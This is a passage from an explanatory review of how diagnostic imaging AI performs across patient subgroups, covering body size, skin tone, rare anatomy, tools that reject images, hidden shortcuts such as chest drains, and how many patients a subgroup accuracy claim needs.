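| Florida | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| 410 further patients, standard machine | 0.907 | 0.932 | 0.925 |
| The same 410 patients, handheld device | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.862 |

The figures do not fall consistently as BMI rises. In three of the five rows, the thinnest patients have the lowest figure, and the confidence intervals within each row overlap. The device mattered more than the patient's size. At the same threshold, sensitivity was 85% with the standard machine and 59% with the handheld one.

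Large bodies were well represented in this AI's training data, where more than a third of patients had a BMI of 30 or more. Experienced sonographers also made the handheld scans, and all the patients were already due for a full heart ultrasound. A hurried doctor in an emergency department might get worse images from the same people.

Other heart ultrasound tools show a similar pattern. *Comprehensive aortic stenosis characterization using multi-view deep learning* reports an AUROC of 0.985 for moderate or severe stenosis in patients with a BMI over 35. *International Validation of Echocardiographic Artificial Intelligence Amyloid Detection Algorithm* found that a tool's performance in detecting amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart, did not vary significantly by BMI.

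*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* reports AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.83 in every subgroup by BMI, age, blood pressure and diabetes. AI models can use the shape and timing of ECG waves as well as their height, which may explain why they handle weak signals better than the old voltage rules do. Another model, which converts ECGs recorded from patients lying face down into standard ones, did worse in thinner people. *Establishment and validation of an electrocardiogram vector-based machine learning model* reports that its sensitivity was 71.7% at a BMI of 24 or below and 93.8% above that. Signal loss through fat cannot explain this gap, because it would lower sensitivity in heavier people.

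*Advancing diagnostic equity through artificial intelligence chest radiograph screening for osteoporosis* divided people aged 50 or over by sex and BMI. Its chest X-ray AI had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 in the groups of women and 0.96 to 1.00 in the groups of men. Some groups were very small, and only five men were underweight. Sensitivity in underweight women was 100%, but the confidence interval was 63% to 100%, which corresponds to detecting eight of eight cases.

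*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) sorted patients into clusters and found that a chest X-ray AI had a sensitivity of only 0.10 in one group of men with high BMI.

### Thinner patients and lung cancer

In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) ran three tools on 5,911 low-dose CT scans from an American trial of screening in heavy smokers. Sybil, an AI that reads the whole scan, was less accurate in thinner people, with an AUROC of 0.81 at a BMI below 25 and 0.86 at 25 or more, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.05). At a threshold set to catch 90% of cancers overall, Sybil falsely flagged 54% of cancer-free scans in the thinner group and 47% in the heavier group.

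Noise from a large body would have produced the opposite result. Image quality is an unlikely cause of the gap because the third tool, PanCan2b, had a wider gap than Sybil without processing the image. PanCan2b is a formula that calculates risk from the patient's age and sex, the size of the nodule and a few other facts that someone enters. Its AUROC was 0.81 in heavier people and 0.73 in thinner ones.

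The patients themselves must differ in some relevant way. One possible difference is emphysema, a lung disease that is common in heavy smokers and often causes weight loss. PanCan2b raises its risk estimate when a patient has emphysema, so if more of the thin patients have it, more of them will score high without having cancer. An AI that reads the scan could also mistake lung damage for signs of cancer.

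Part of the apparent effect of low BMI on Sybil's accuracy may be an effect of height or sex. Accuracy was 0.84 both in people above 180 pounds and in those below, but it was 0.87 in people up to 68 inches tall and 0.80 in taller people. Most of the taller people were men, and Sybil was less accurate in men than in women.

### Where the tissue lies

BMI does not distinguish fat from muscle or show where a person's fat is. A muscular person and a sedentary one can have the same BMI, and fat on the hips does not affect an ultrasound beam aimed at the liver.

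*Optimization of measurements with an ultrasound attenuation coefficient algorithm* tested a non-AI method for measuring liver fat and compared how obesity and skin-to-liver distance affected its accuracy. Accuracy was "acceptable to excellent" in obese people, but "poor to acceptable" where the distance exceeded 25 millimetres. A sonographer can measure this distance on the screen in seconds. For ultrasound AI, results grouped by skin-to-liver distance would probably be more useful to a doctor than results grouped by BMI.

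Body size can affect some ultrasound views more than others. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, nurses, health workers and family doctors in rural and remote communities scanned 181 people with AI guidance. They got diagnostic images in 72% of views from beside the breastbone and 55% of views from the tip of the heart. A larger body surface area sharply reduced the odds of a diagnostic image from the tip of the heart (odds ratio 0.16) but had no significant effect on the view from beside the breastbone.

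Body size may do most of its harm when images are being acquired. Most studies of AI accuracy miss this stage because they exclude patients without a usable image. The remedy may be to give technicians more time. *Challenges in the diagnosis of heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* describes research in which technicians who were not rushed could measure the hearts of severely obese people about as often and as reproducibly as those of other people, although the images were worse. If staff expect a scan of an obese patient to fail, they may stop trying too early.

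### Dense breasts

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared screening with an AI second reader to screening with a human one in 45,602 British women. It found no notable difference between the two in any category of breast density.

That result is reassuring about replacing the second reader. It doesn't show that AI is as sensitive in dense breasts as in fatty ones, because sensitivity could fall in both arms, as one would expect if density makes images harder for everyone to read. Twenty-five of the 29 subgroups also contained fewer than 300 cancers, so the study could have missed moderate differences. The largest deficits for AI are fragile too, because they rest on few cancers. On Siemens machines, the AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference of two cancers out of 35.

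The British study tested detection, so it doesn't contradict the false positives that the American tomosynthesis AI's risk score gave in extremely dense breasts.

### Skin tone

Pigment could shift a skin AI's scores without affecting how well it ranks lesions, and a separate threshold could largely correct that shift, as with the pneumonia tool in older patients. If pigment hides a lesion's border, however, the AI ranks lesions less accurately, and the developers need better images or a better model.

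Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* to compare patient groups across 133 models and more than 700,000 chest, skin and retinal images. They found no significant difference in ranking between races in any of 117 chest X-ray models. This result is not evidence about skin tone, because X-rays do not record pigment. A model that reads photographs could still fail on dark skin. Race is also a poor measure of skin tone, which varies widely within every racial category.

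A convincing test of a skin AI would use photographs of lesions diagnosed by biopsy, with skin tone measured or graded by people who did not know the diagnosis. It would also have to compare similar lesions across skin tones, because melanoma in people with dark skin more often appears on the palms, soles or nail beds, where it looks different and where a training set may contain few examples. A lower sensitivity in dark skin could therefore come from the location of the cancers as well as the pigment around them. Adding more photographs of dark forearms to the training set would help only with the effect of pigment.

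### Anatomy that test sets rarely contain

Some people have six lumbar vertebrae instead of five, or a rib attached to the top one. Some have a curved spine, which twists the vertebrae and crowds the ribs on one side. About one person in 10,000 has situs inversus, in which the heart and other organs are on the opposite side from usual. Many of these people are healthy, but their anatomy can cause software to make errors. For example, if a patient has six lumbar vertebrae, a program that numbers them by counting upwards from the pelvis may report a fracture one level away from its true location.

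The Danish chest X-ray study had 2,040 patients, so it had about an 18% chance of including anyone with situs inversus. Measuring sensitivity in this group requires patients who also have the disease being detected. About 19% of the Danish patients had airspace disease. At that rate, finding 50 patients with both situs inversus and airspace disease would take about 2.6 million X-rays.

A tool can fail on such a patient without warning because it returns a score for every image. A score of 0.03 for pneumonia means that the image resembled the training images without pneumonia more than those with it. The score does not measure whether the image closely resembled any of them. A person who sees a heart on the wrong side will check whether the film is reversed, but an ordinary classifier has no such step unless its developers add one.

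Researchers can offset the shortage of rare cases by collecting them deliberately. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, tested Sonio Suspect, a tool for detecting eight abnormal findings before birth, including chest or abdominal organs on the opposite side of the body from normal. From 6,452 images, they selected 250 with an abnormal finding, about 31 of each kind. With the tool's help, doctors' average sensitivity across the eight findings rose from 54.2% to 88.5%, and specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%.

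The AI in this study was built to detect situs inversus, so the study doesn't show how well an AI built for another purpose works in a patient who has it. Morisset and colleagues also found that when the tool missed an abnormality, the doctors agreed with it 70% of the time, so a human reader is only a partial safeguard against silent failure.

Diagnostic AI can be less accurate in patients with unusual anatomy. The aortic valve normally has three flaps, but some people are born with two and tend to develop stenosis younger. *Comprehensive aortic stenosis characterization using multi-view deep learning* reports slightly lower accuracy in its small group with two-flap valves. *AI-navigated shoulder injection*, a review, cites an AI that could not correctly outline 30% of shoulders with bone loss in the socket. It also describes a trial of only 32 people in which AI-guided injections succeeded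 in 92% of patients with normal BMI and 65% of those with a BMI above 35.

### Abnormal ribs and metal in the spine

Unlike many earlier studies of rib fractures, Sun and colleagues' study did not exclude people with congenital rib abnormalities, earlier rib surgery, bone tumours or severe image artefacts. The AI still had an AUROC of 0.97 for deciding whether a patient had any fracture. It identified 95.7% of patients with fractures, compared with the 69.2% that two radiologists had identified in their original reports. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the software is robust.

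However, the study did not count the patients with unusual ribs or report their results separately. The AI missed eight patients with fractures, and the overall result would be the same if all eight had unusual ribs. The researchers recorded fractures in a thirteenth rib, an extra rib on a lumbar vertebra, but pooled them with fractures in the tenth to twelfth ribs.

Scoring the AI by patient rather than by rib also makes the task easier. The 188 patients with fractures had 826 fractures, an average of more than four each, and the AI had to find only one to classify a patient correctly. Per rib, the AUROC was 0.853 and sensitivity was 70.9%. If the AI detects 71% of fractures and misses are independent, it will miss all four fractures in a patient less than 1% of the time. An AI that missed every fracture in a deformed rib could still classify the patient correctly by finding a fracture in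 a normal rib.

The results from a spine-implant tool are less encouraging. *AI struggles with external spinal implant scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. After spinal surgery, doctors measure the angles between vertebrae on side-view X-rays, but screws and rods cover part of the bone. The tool erases the metal from the image, fills the gap with what the bone underneath probably looks like, and passes the result to software that outlines the vertebrae.

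The researchers had 2,486 cases from one institution and 217 patients from another. At the first, the average error in the angle between the fourth and fifth lumbar vertebrae fell from about 16 degrees to 4.7. At the second, it fell from about 14 degrees to between 9.5 and 9.7, and this improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Yesil considers an error near 10 degrees too large for surgeons judging whether a fusion has worked. The second institution may have used different implants or X-ray machines, but it is unclear from the summary which of these mattered.

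The number of implant X-rays rejected as unusable fell by almost the same proportion at both hospitals, from 95 to 34 at the first and from 110 to 38 at the second. At the second hospital, the tool accepted many more images, but the measurements were still unreliable. A buyer who looked only at the rejection rate would think the tool worked equally well at both.

These two studies don't conflict. The rib study averaged its results over all patients, including a small, uncounted number with unusual anatomy, and the AI had several chances to be right about each patient. The spine study reported results for implants specifically and required an exact angle at one place. It is the better guide to how AI performs on unusual anatomy, although it tested metal implants rather than natural variants. Neither study gives a usable figure for patients with a fused or missing rib.

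### Refusing to read an image

A tool can check an image before interpreting it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in 2020. It tells the user how to move the ultrasound probe and displays a live meter of image quality. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle. This figure measures image adequacy, not diagnostic accuracy. In the rural study, 55% of views from the tip of the heart were usable, which suggests that results can be much worse elsewhere, though that study judged single views rather than whole scans.

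A quality meter works best during the examination, when the operator can still repeat a poor scan. Afterwards, the software can only reject it. BrightHeart's fetal heart software, described in *Oral Concurrent Session 6* (2026), analyses a scan only if it includes at least two seconds of each of three standard views. Sonio Suspect can return "Can't be Analyzed", but only when checking for organs on the wrong side. It always gives a conclusion for its other findings.

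Kabra and colleagues tried to predict errors directly, since an AI can be wrong even when the image is clear. Their program uses numbers from inside a trained network to find the past heart scans most similar to a new one, then predicts the AI's error on the new scan from the errors on those scans. If the predicted error is too high, the AI gives no estimate. Averaged over all possible cut-offs for the predicted error, the error on the remaining scans was about 5 percentage points for both AIs.

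Because the hospital had many contrast scans, this approach can learn that they are risky, but it is less suited to rare anatomy. The records contain few or no cases similar to a heart on the right side of the chest, so the program will base its prediction on scans that resemble it only loosely. Flagging images that are unlike everything in the training data might work better, although it would also reject some that are unusual but harmless.

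Rejecting scans can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 100 obese and 100 thinner patients have a heart defect. The tool rejects 30 scans from the obese group and 10 from the thinner group, and finds 90% of the defects in the scans it reads from each group. Its sensitivity looks equal if the rejected scans are left out, but it has found the defect in only 63 of the obese patients, compared with 81 of the thinner ones.

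| | Scans refused | Defects found | Sensitivity, scans read | Sensitivity, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obese patients | 30 | 63 of 70 | 90% | 63% |
| Thinner patients | 10 | 81 of 90 | 90% | 81% |

A study that leaves out the refused scans would report no difference between the groups, and something similar may have happened with BrightHeart's software. In *AI Enhanced Prenatal Ultrasound Improves Detection of Congenital Heart Defects* (Spiegelman, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues, 2026), 14 doctors read 200 fetal scans with the software's help. Their AUROC was 0.963 when the mother's BMI was under 25 and 0.996 when it was 35 or more. The paper concludes that the tool effectively offsets the known difficulty of scanning larger women. But the main report on these scans, *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software* (2025), states that the researchers included only scans with interpretable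 standard views, so a scan was left out if the mother's size had hidden the baby's heart. The results support using the software on readable scans from larger women, but don't show how many of their scans are readable.

Patients for whom the AI gives no result still need a diagnosis. Where a specialist can repeat the scan the same day, withholding a result is clearly better than guessing. In a remote clinic, patients may have to travel a long way for another scan, and some won't go. Groups refused a result can also remain unstudied. The review *Not All Patients Need a CT When the Appendix Is Not Seen* describes a study of ultrasound for appendicitis that excluded obese patients. Because there is so little evidence about them, the review supports current advice to send patients with a high BMI for CT, which exposes them to radiation that some might not need.

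A tool can refuse scans from unexpected groups of patients. In Kabra and colleagues' data, patients with poor-quality scans were older, more often female and less often obese than other patients. A hospital that checked refusals only by BMI would have missed them. Developers should report how many scans a tool refuses in each group, and its sensitivity across everyone who came to be scanned.

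## Recorded and hidden subgroups

A subgroup is a set of patients who share a characteristic, such as being over 80, and for whom researchers can compute an AI's performance separately. An intersection of subgroups contains the patients who share several characteristics, such as women over 80 with pacemakers. An AI can perform well on average in women, in people over 80 and in people with pacemakers but badly in patients who belong to all three groups, because these patients make up only a small part of each group.

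Even a large study may include few patients who share several characteristics. If 10% of 2,000 patients are over 80, half of those are women and one in ten of these women has a pacemaker, only ten patients belong to all three groups, and perhaps two of them have the disease. The number of possible intersections also grows with every characteristic added. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) used 91 recorded characteristics, which gave 34,716 possible groups defined by one or two of them. Their model predicted which hospital patients would deteriorate, but diagnostic AI has the same problem. Their search program found 13 groups in which the model performed poorly, nine of them intersections. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall, 0.91 in patients with sepsis and 0.85 in those with both sepsis and anaemia. Checking one characteristic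 at a time would have revealed the weakness in sepsis, but not that it was greater in patients who also had anaemia.

A hidden subgroup is a set of similar cases that no recorded label identifies and on which the AI does unusually badly or well. Searching the records cannot find it, even with every combination of labels, but the shared feature may be obvious to anyone who looks at the images.

### Collapsed lungs that already had a drain

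The best-known hidden subgroup is patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) but no chest drain. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined an AI trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the AI's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test images. The AUROC was 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

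The AI was using the drain as a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the AI could help only those without one. The relevant figure for an emergency department is therefore 0.77.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues state that 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, which does not fit the paper's other figures. If they compared both kinds of collapsed lung with the same set of other X-rays, the overall AUROC should be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.91. A drain share of about 60% would give the reported 0.87. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) also reports lower shares in the NIH collection, with drains in 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with a collapsed lung. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not depend on the drain share, but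 the share determines how much the overall AUROC overstates the AI's performance on collapsed lungs without a drain.

Other researchers have since found the same pattern. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for a newer kind of model that learned from X-rays and written reports together.

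The smaller gap in 2026 does not show that newer models have stopped using the shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without a collapsed lung by whether they had a drain. When everyone in a comparison has a drain, the drain can't help the AI identify who has a collapsed lung, so even an AI that relied heavily on drains might show only a small gap. The drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from software and were unreliable. The researchers inspected five images by eye, and three showed a drain the software had missed.

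An AI can avoid this failure. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial product from Annalise, the company behind one of the four tools in the Danish study. Its developers had trained it to recognise 124 findings, including drains. The AUROC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. The group without drains included only 65 collapsed lungs, the test images came from the same sources as the training images, and the company paid for the study. The result still makes sense, because an AI trained to recognise drains should be less likely to confuse them with the disease.

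### How subgroup discovery works

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subgroups. First, experts can list the important kinds of case in advance and label them all, which works if the list is good. For example, labelling hip X-rays this way showed that an AI with an AUROC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones. Second, experts can look through the AI's errors for something the cases have in common, as the radiologist did with the drains. Third, a computer can sort the cases into groups, which researchers call subgroup discovery.

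1. A trained network turns each image into a long list of numbers, its features. Images that look alike to the network get similar numbers. Some methods use the features inside the AI under test, and others use those of a separate network together with the AI's score.
2. A program compresses the list, because distances between very long lists are hard to use.
3. A clustering program divides the images into groups with similar numbers. Nobody tells it what the groups should be.
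4. The researchers compute accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in each cluster and pick out the unusual ones.
5. They check whether any recorded trait is much more common in a cluster than outside it. If none is, a doctor can look at the images.

A simple form of clustering, used to find hidden subgroups, partly worked in 2020. Among the collapsed lungs, drains were present in 17% of the cluster with the most errors and 84% of the cluster with the fewest. The method failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where the AI was much worse at recognising worn joints than metal implants, but the clusters contained nearly equal shares of each.

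Olesen and colleagues clustered patients by the AI's own features, separating those with the disease from those without, so that the errors in each cluster were either all misses or all false alarms. They found a new suspected shortcut for atelectasis, in which part of a lung has lost its air. Among X-rays without atelectasis, ECG cables were visible in 95% of a sample from the worst cluster and 10% of a sample from the best. The AI had apparently learned to treat the cables as a sign of disease. The researchers had to label only 400 images to find this, because the clusters narrowed the search.

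### Fifteen clusters in the Stanford X-rays

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, by Bissoto and colleagues, is the most thorough test of the method so far on real medical images. It uses 223,228 chest X-rays from Stanford, with unusually rich records. The researchers trained an AI to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 of the images. These are some of the results for recorded groups, where accuracy is the share of all X-rays that the AI classified correctly:

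| Recorded group | X-rays | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22,281 | 87% | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |
| Up to age 60 | 10,032 | 91% | 51% | 95% | 0.88 |
| Over 60 | 12,229 | 84% | 45% | 92% | 0.83 |
| Normal weight | 6,492 | 87% | 43% | 94% | 0.85 |
| BMI over 40 | 711 | 81% | 47% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Beam from behind (standard) | 2,960 | 89% | 59% | 93% | 0.90 |
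| Beam from the front | 16,032 | 87% | 46% | 94% | 0.85 |

Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing these groups because it depends on how common the disease is. This AI misses about half the enlarged hearts but wrongly flags few normal ones, so it makes more errors in groups where enlarged hearts are more common. The table implies that roughly 23% of the X-rays in the heaviest group showed an enlarged heart, compared with 14% at normal weight. If the share had been 14% in both groups, accuracy in the heaviest group would have been about 85%, and most of the six-point gap would have disappeared.

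To find hidden subgroups, Bissoto and colleagues combined features from CLIP, a network trained on ordinary pictures and their captions, with the score of the AI under test, and used them to form 15 clusters. Across the clusters, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and sensitivity from 10% to 98%, much wider ranges than in the recorded groups. The table shows seven of the clusters, described by their most over-represented traits.

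| Distinctive traits | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High AI scores | 61% | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| High AI scores, pacemaker, beam from behind | 76% | 77% | 76% | 0.87 |
| Women, high AI scores, tubes or other devices | 77% | 59% | 83% | 0.81 |
| Men, high BMI | 89% | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |
| Tubes or other devices | 91% | 15% | 98% | 0.82 |
| None found | 88% | 22% | 96% | 0.82 |
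| Beam from behind | 92% | 44% | 96% | 0.89 |

The researchers correctly conclude that discovering hidden subgroups reveals gaps that recorded groups miss, but much of the difference in range comes from how the program formed the clusters.

### Clusters made from the AI's own answers

The AI had its lowest accuracy in the first cluster in the table, where it flagged nearly every X-ray. When an AI flags everything in a group, its sensitivity there is 100%, its specificity is 0% and its accuracy equals the share of the group with the disease. In this cluster, 61% of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart and accuracy was 61%, so about 61% of the flags were right. Across the whole test set, just under 60% of the flags were right, based on the overall figures. A flag in this cluster was therefore about as trustworthy as usual, even though accuracy was lowest there.

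The clustering program had the AI's score as one of its inputs, so it was bound to group some high-scoring X-rays together. If the researchers had cut the test set into 15 bands by score, sensitivity would have been 100% in every band above the threshold and 0% in every band below it. That is the widest range possible, but it would give no information about the patients. The sorting also partly explains the low AUROC of 0.67, because the AI gave these X-rays similar scores, which left little difference to rank them by.

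Grouping flagged cases into a few clusters lowers sensitivity in the others. Suppose 100 X-rays show an enlarged heart and the AI flags 47 of them. If one cluster consists of 20 flagged X-rays, the AI has flagged 27 of the remaining 80, or 34%. In the Stanford data, 11 of the 15 clusters had a sensitivity below the overall 47%, which is about what one would expect from such grouping.

The cluster of men with high BMI is more informative, because 10% is far below 34%. But its confidence interval is about 20 percentage points wide, which implies that the cluster included only about 35 X-rays with an enlarged heart, of which the AI flagged three or four. The cluster's AUROC was also lower (0.77, compared with 0.86 overall), which suggests that the AI really is worse at these images.

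The AI's sensitivity in this cluster was only 10%, but enlarged hearts were uncommon there, so a doctor could trust a negative result about as much as usual. About 8 of every 100 X-rays that the AI cleared in the cluster showed an enlarged heart, compared with about 9 in 100 across the test set. A positive result was much less useful, since only about one in seven was correct. Neither result changed the probability of disease much.

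The label "men, high BMI" means that both traits were more common in the cluster than outside it, so these figures do not apply to heavy men in general. Sensitivity was 47% among everyone with a recorded BMI over 40 and 48% among all men. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with the cluster's characteristics for manual assessment, but choosing them by weight and sex would pick out many patients on whom the AI does no worse than average. A hospital would instead have to run the clustering program on each new X-ray and choose patients by cluster.

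The pacemaker cluster may be the most useful finding. The AI wrongly flagged 24% of the normal hearts in it, compared with 6% overall, while the AUROC was as good as elsewhere. This suggests the AI gives everyone in the cluster a higher score, perhaps because people with pacemakers often have enlarged hearts. High scores helped define this cluster too, but when the researchers replaced CLIP with a network trained on biomedical images, a pacemaker cluster appeared again, with a false alarm rate of 30%.

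The cluster of men with high BMI did not reappear with the second network, which instead produced a cluster of older patients, for whom the AI's sensitivity was 17%, and several clusters marked by lung disease. The AI and test images were the same in both cases, so the choice of network partly determines which subgroups researchers find.

The researchers also tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They added fake hospital tags and bright vertical lines to X-rays, mostly to those showing an enlarged heart, and trained an AI on the altered images. The clusters separated all four combinations of tag and line. This shows that the method can recover a strong shortcut, though a tag that is always in the same corner is easier to find than a faint difference in anatomy.

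### Guessing the missing records

Hospitals often lack the records needed for an ordinary subgroup analysis. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes CAPRA, a method that infers missing traits from the image. Separate networks estimate, for instance, the patient's age band and the image quality. CAPRA then corrects the networks' probabilities using a small set of patients with full records. Each resulting group has a name that a doctor can understand, unlike a group found by clustering.

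If the networks misclassified patients at random, the accuracy gap between the inferred groups would be smaller than the true gap. For example, if two equally large groups have accuracies of 90% and 70%, and the method puts 80% of patients in the right group, the first inferred group has an accuracy of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%, or 86%. The second has an accuracy of 74%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

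The published results do not follow this rule. The table compares the gaps Li and colleagues found between groups based on the true records with the gaps they found between groups CAPRA had inferred.

| Images | Main trait | Patients in the right group | Gap, true groups | Gap, inferred groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Age | 83.3% | 4.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Skin lesions | Place on the body | 81.7% | 33.4 points | 10.8 points |
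| Chest X-rays | Direction of the beam | 70.5% | 6.3 points | 22.5 points |

With the inferred groups, the measured gap shrank by two thirds in the skin images and more than tripled in the other two sets, so CAPRA's wrong guesses can't be random. One possible reason is that images whose age band is hard to guess, such as blurred ones, are also hard to diagnose, so the AI's errors are concentrated in whichever group receives them. Agreement on beam direction in the chest X-rays is also low for such a simple trait. In the Stanford test set, 84% of the X-rays with a recorded beam direction had the beam from the front, so always guessing "front" would have been right more often than CAPRA.

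Li and colleagues warn against treating the inferred traits as the real ones. The method can point to a trait worth recording properly, but a hospital could not use it to report an AI's accuracy in older patients.

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, group images by appearance alone instead of by named traits. They found seven clusters in 9,948 images of skin lesions. One contained no cancers, and in the other six the AUROC for cancer ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. The clusters matched age and sex only weakly.

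They also report that the AI was less reliable, as measured by the Brier score, in clusters with more cancer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer), so lower is better. But if a share *p* of a cluster's lesions are cancers, giving every lesion the probability *p* yields a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which rises as *p* approaches one half. For a cluster with 18.55% cancers, this formula gives 0.151, and the AI scored 0.1506. The AI's scores in the other clusters are also close to the formula. The differences between clusters therefore mostly reflect how common cancer was in each, and the AI did little better than giving every lesion its cluster's cancer rate.

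Masroor and colleagues use the clusters in training to even out performance, and prove that this also protects recorded groups if each group is made up of whole clusters, because a group's average error then cannot exceed that of the worst cluster. Their data do not meet this condition. Men made up between 39% and 70% of every cluster, so no combination of whole clusters contains only women. An AI could classify about 90% of the lesions in each cluster correctly while getting nearly all of the men's right and far fewer of the women's.

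### Should recorded groups come first?

The reasons to start with recorded groups are partly practical. A doctor knows whether a patient is over 60 but not whether their X-ray belongs to the sixth of 15 clusters. Researchers can choose a short list of recorded groups before seeing any results, which limits the false alarms that come from testing many groups. Age and sex also don't depend on the AI's score, so they avoid the circularity of the high-scoring cluster. A second team can also repeat the analysis at another hospital using groups that mean the same thing.

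Recorded groups would never have revealed the chest drains, because no record mentioned them. Recorded groups can also suggest the wrong cause. Several studies had found that AI detected collapsed lungs with different accuracy in men and women, and researchers had looked for an anatomical explanation. Olesen and colleagues found that, among Stanford patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. An AI that relies on drains will therefore give more false alarms in the men. When the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. Some difference may remain, but drains are the likely main cause. Balancing the sexes in the training data would not have removed the AI's reliance on drains.

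The same example also supports starting with recorded groups, because a gap between men and women led researchers to look for a hidden cause. Recorded groups are the better place to start, provided they cover how staff took the image as well as who the patient was. In the Stanford data, sensitivity differed by 13 points between the two beam directions and by only 2 points between men and women.

After that, a radiologist should review a sample of the misses and false alarms, which is how the drains were discovered. Clustering is most useful as a third step, to suggest features that nobody has thought of labelling. Researchers should then label the suspected feature and measure its effect in patients whose data were not used to form the clusters. The Stanford records already contain sex and BMI, so as a first check the researchers could compute sensitivity for the men with high BMI without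 collecting new data.

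## How many patients a claim about a subgroup needs

Overall sensitivity is a weighted average across groups of patients, just as it is across grades of severity. Suppose a group makes up a share *x* of the people with the disease, and the AI's sensitivity is *s* in the group and *r* in everyone else. The overall sensitivity *S* is then

*S* = *xs* + (1 − *x*)*r*

For a given *S*, the group's sensitivity is lowest when the AI finds every case outside the group, so that *r* = 1. Solving for *s* gives

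lowest possible *s* = 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*

or zero if the result is negative. Walston and colleagues apply this formula to a chest X-ray product from Lunit, whose published sensitivities averaged 84%. Women averaged 47% of the patients, so the sensitivity in women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. In other words, the AI misses 16 of every 100 people with the disease, and if all 16 are among the 47 women, it has found only 31 of the 47.

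An AI with an overall sensitivity of 84% could miss everyone in a group that makes up 10% of the people with the disease. Out of 100 people with the disease, it could find 84 of the 90 outside the group and none of the 10 in it. In studies that reported race, Black patients typically made up 9.8% of the patients. If they made up the same share of the people with the disease, even an overall sensitivity of 95% would allow a sensitivity as low as about 49% in Black patients.

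These figures are extremes, because no real AI finds every case outside one group. If the Lunit product found 90% of cases in men, its sensitivity in women would be 77%. The formula should use the group's share of people with the disease, but Walston and colleagues use its share of all patients, which is the same only if the disease is equally common in every group. If women were 40% of the people with the disease, the lowest possible sensitivity in women would be 60% instead of 66%.

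### What twenty patients can show

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring sensitivity in the group itself, but they need enough patients. Suppose an AI finds the disease in 18 of 20 patients over 80 who have it. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97%. This is a Wilson interval, which contains every true sensitivity *p* that satisfies

|0.90 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20)

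The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true value. At *p* = 0.70 it is about 0.10, so a measured value of 0.90 is just within the limit. A simpler textbook formula uses the measured 90% in the square root instead of *p* and gives an interval of 77% to 103%, although the true value can't exceed 100%. If the AI finds all 20 cases, the simpler formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

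| Patients with the disease | Found by the AI | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70–97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85–93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88–92% |

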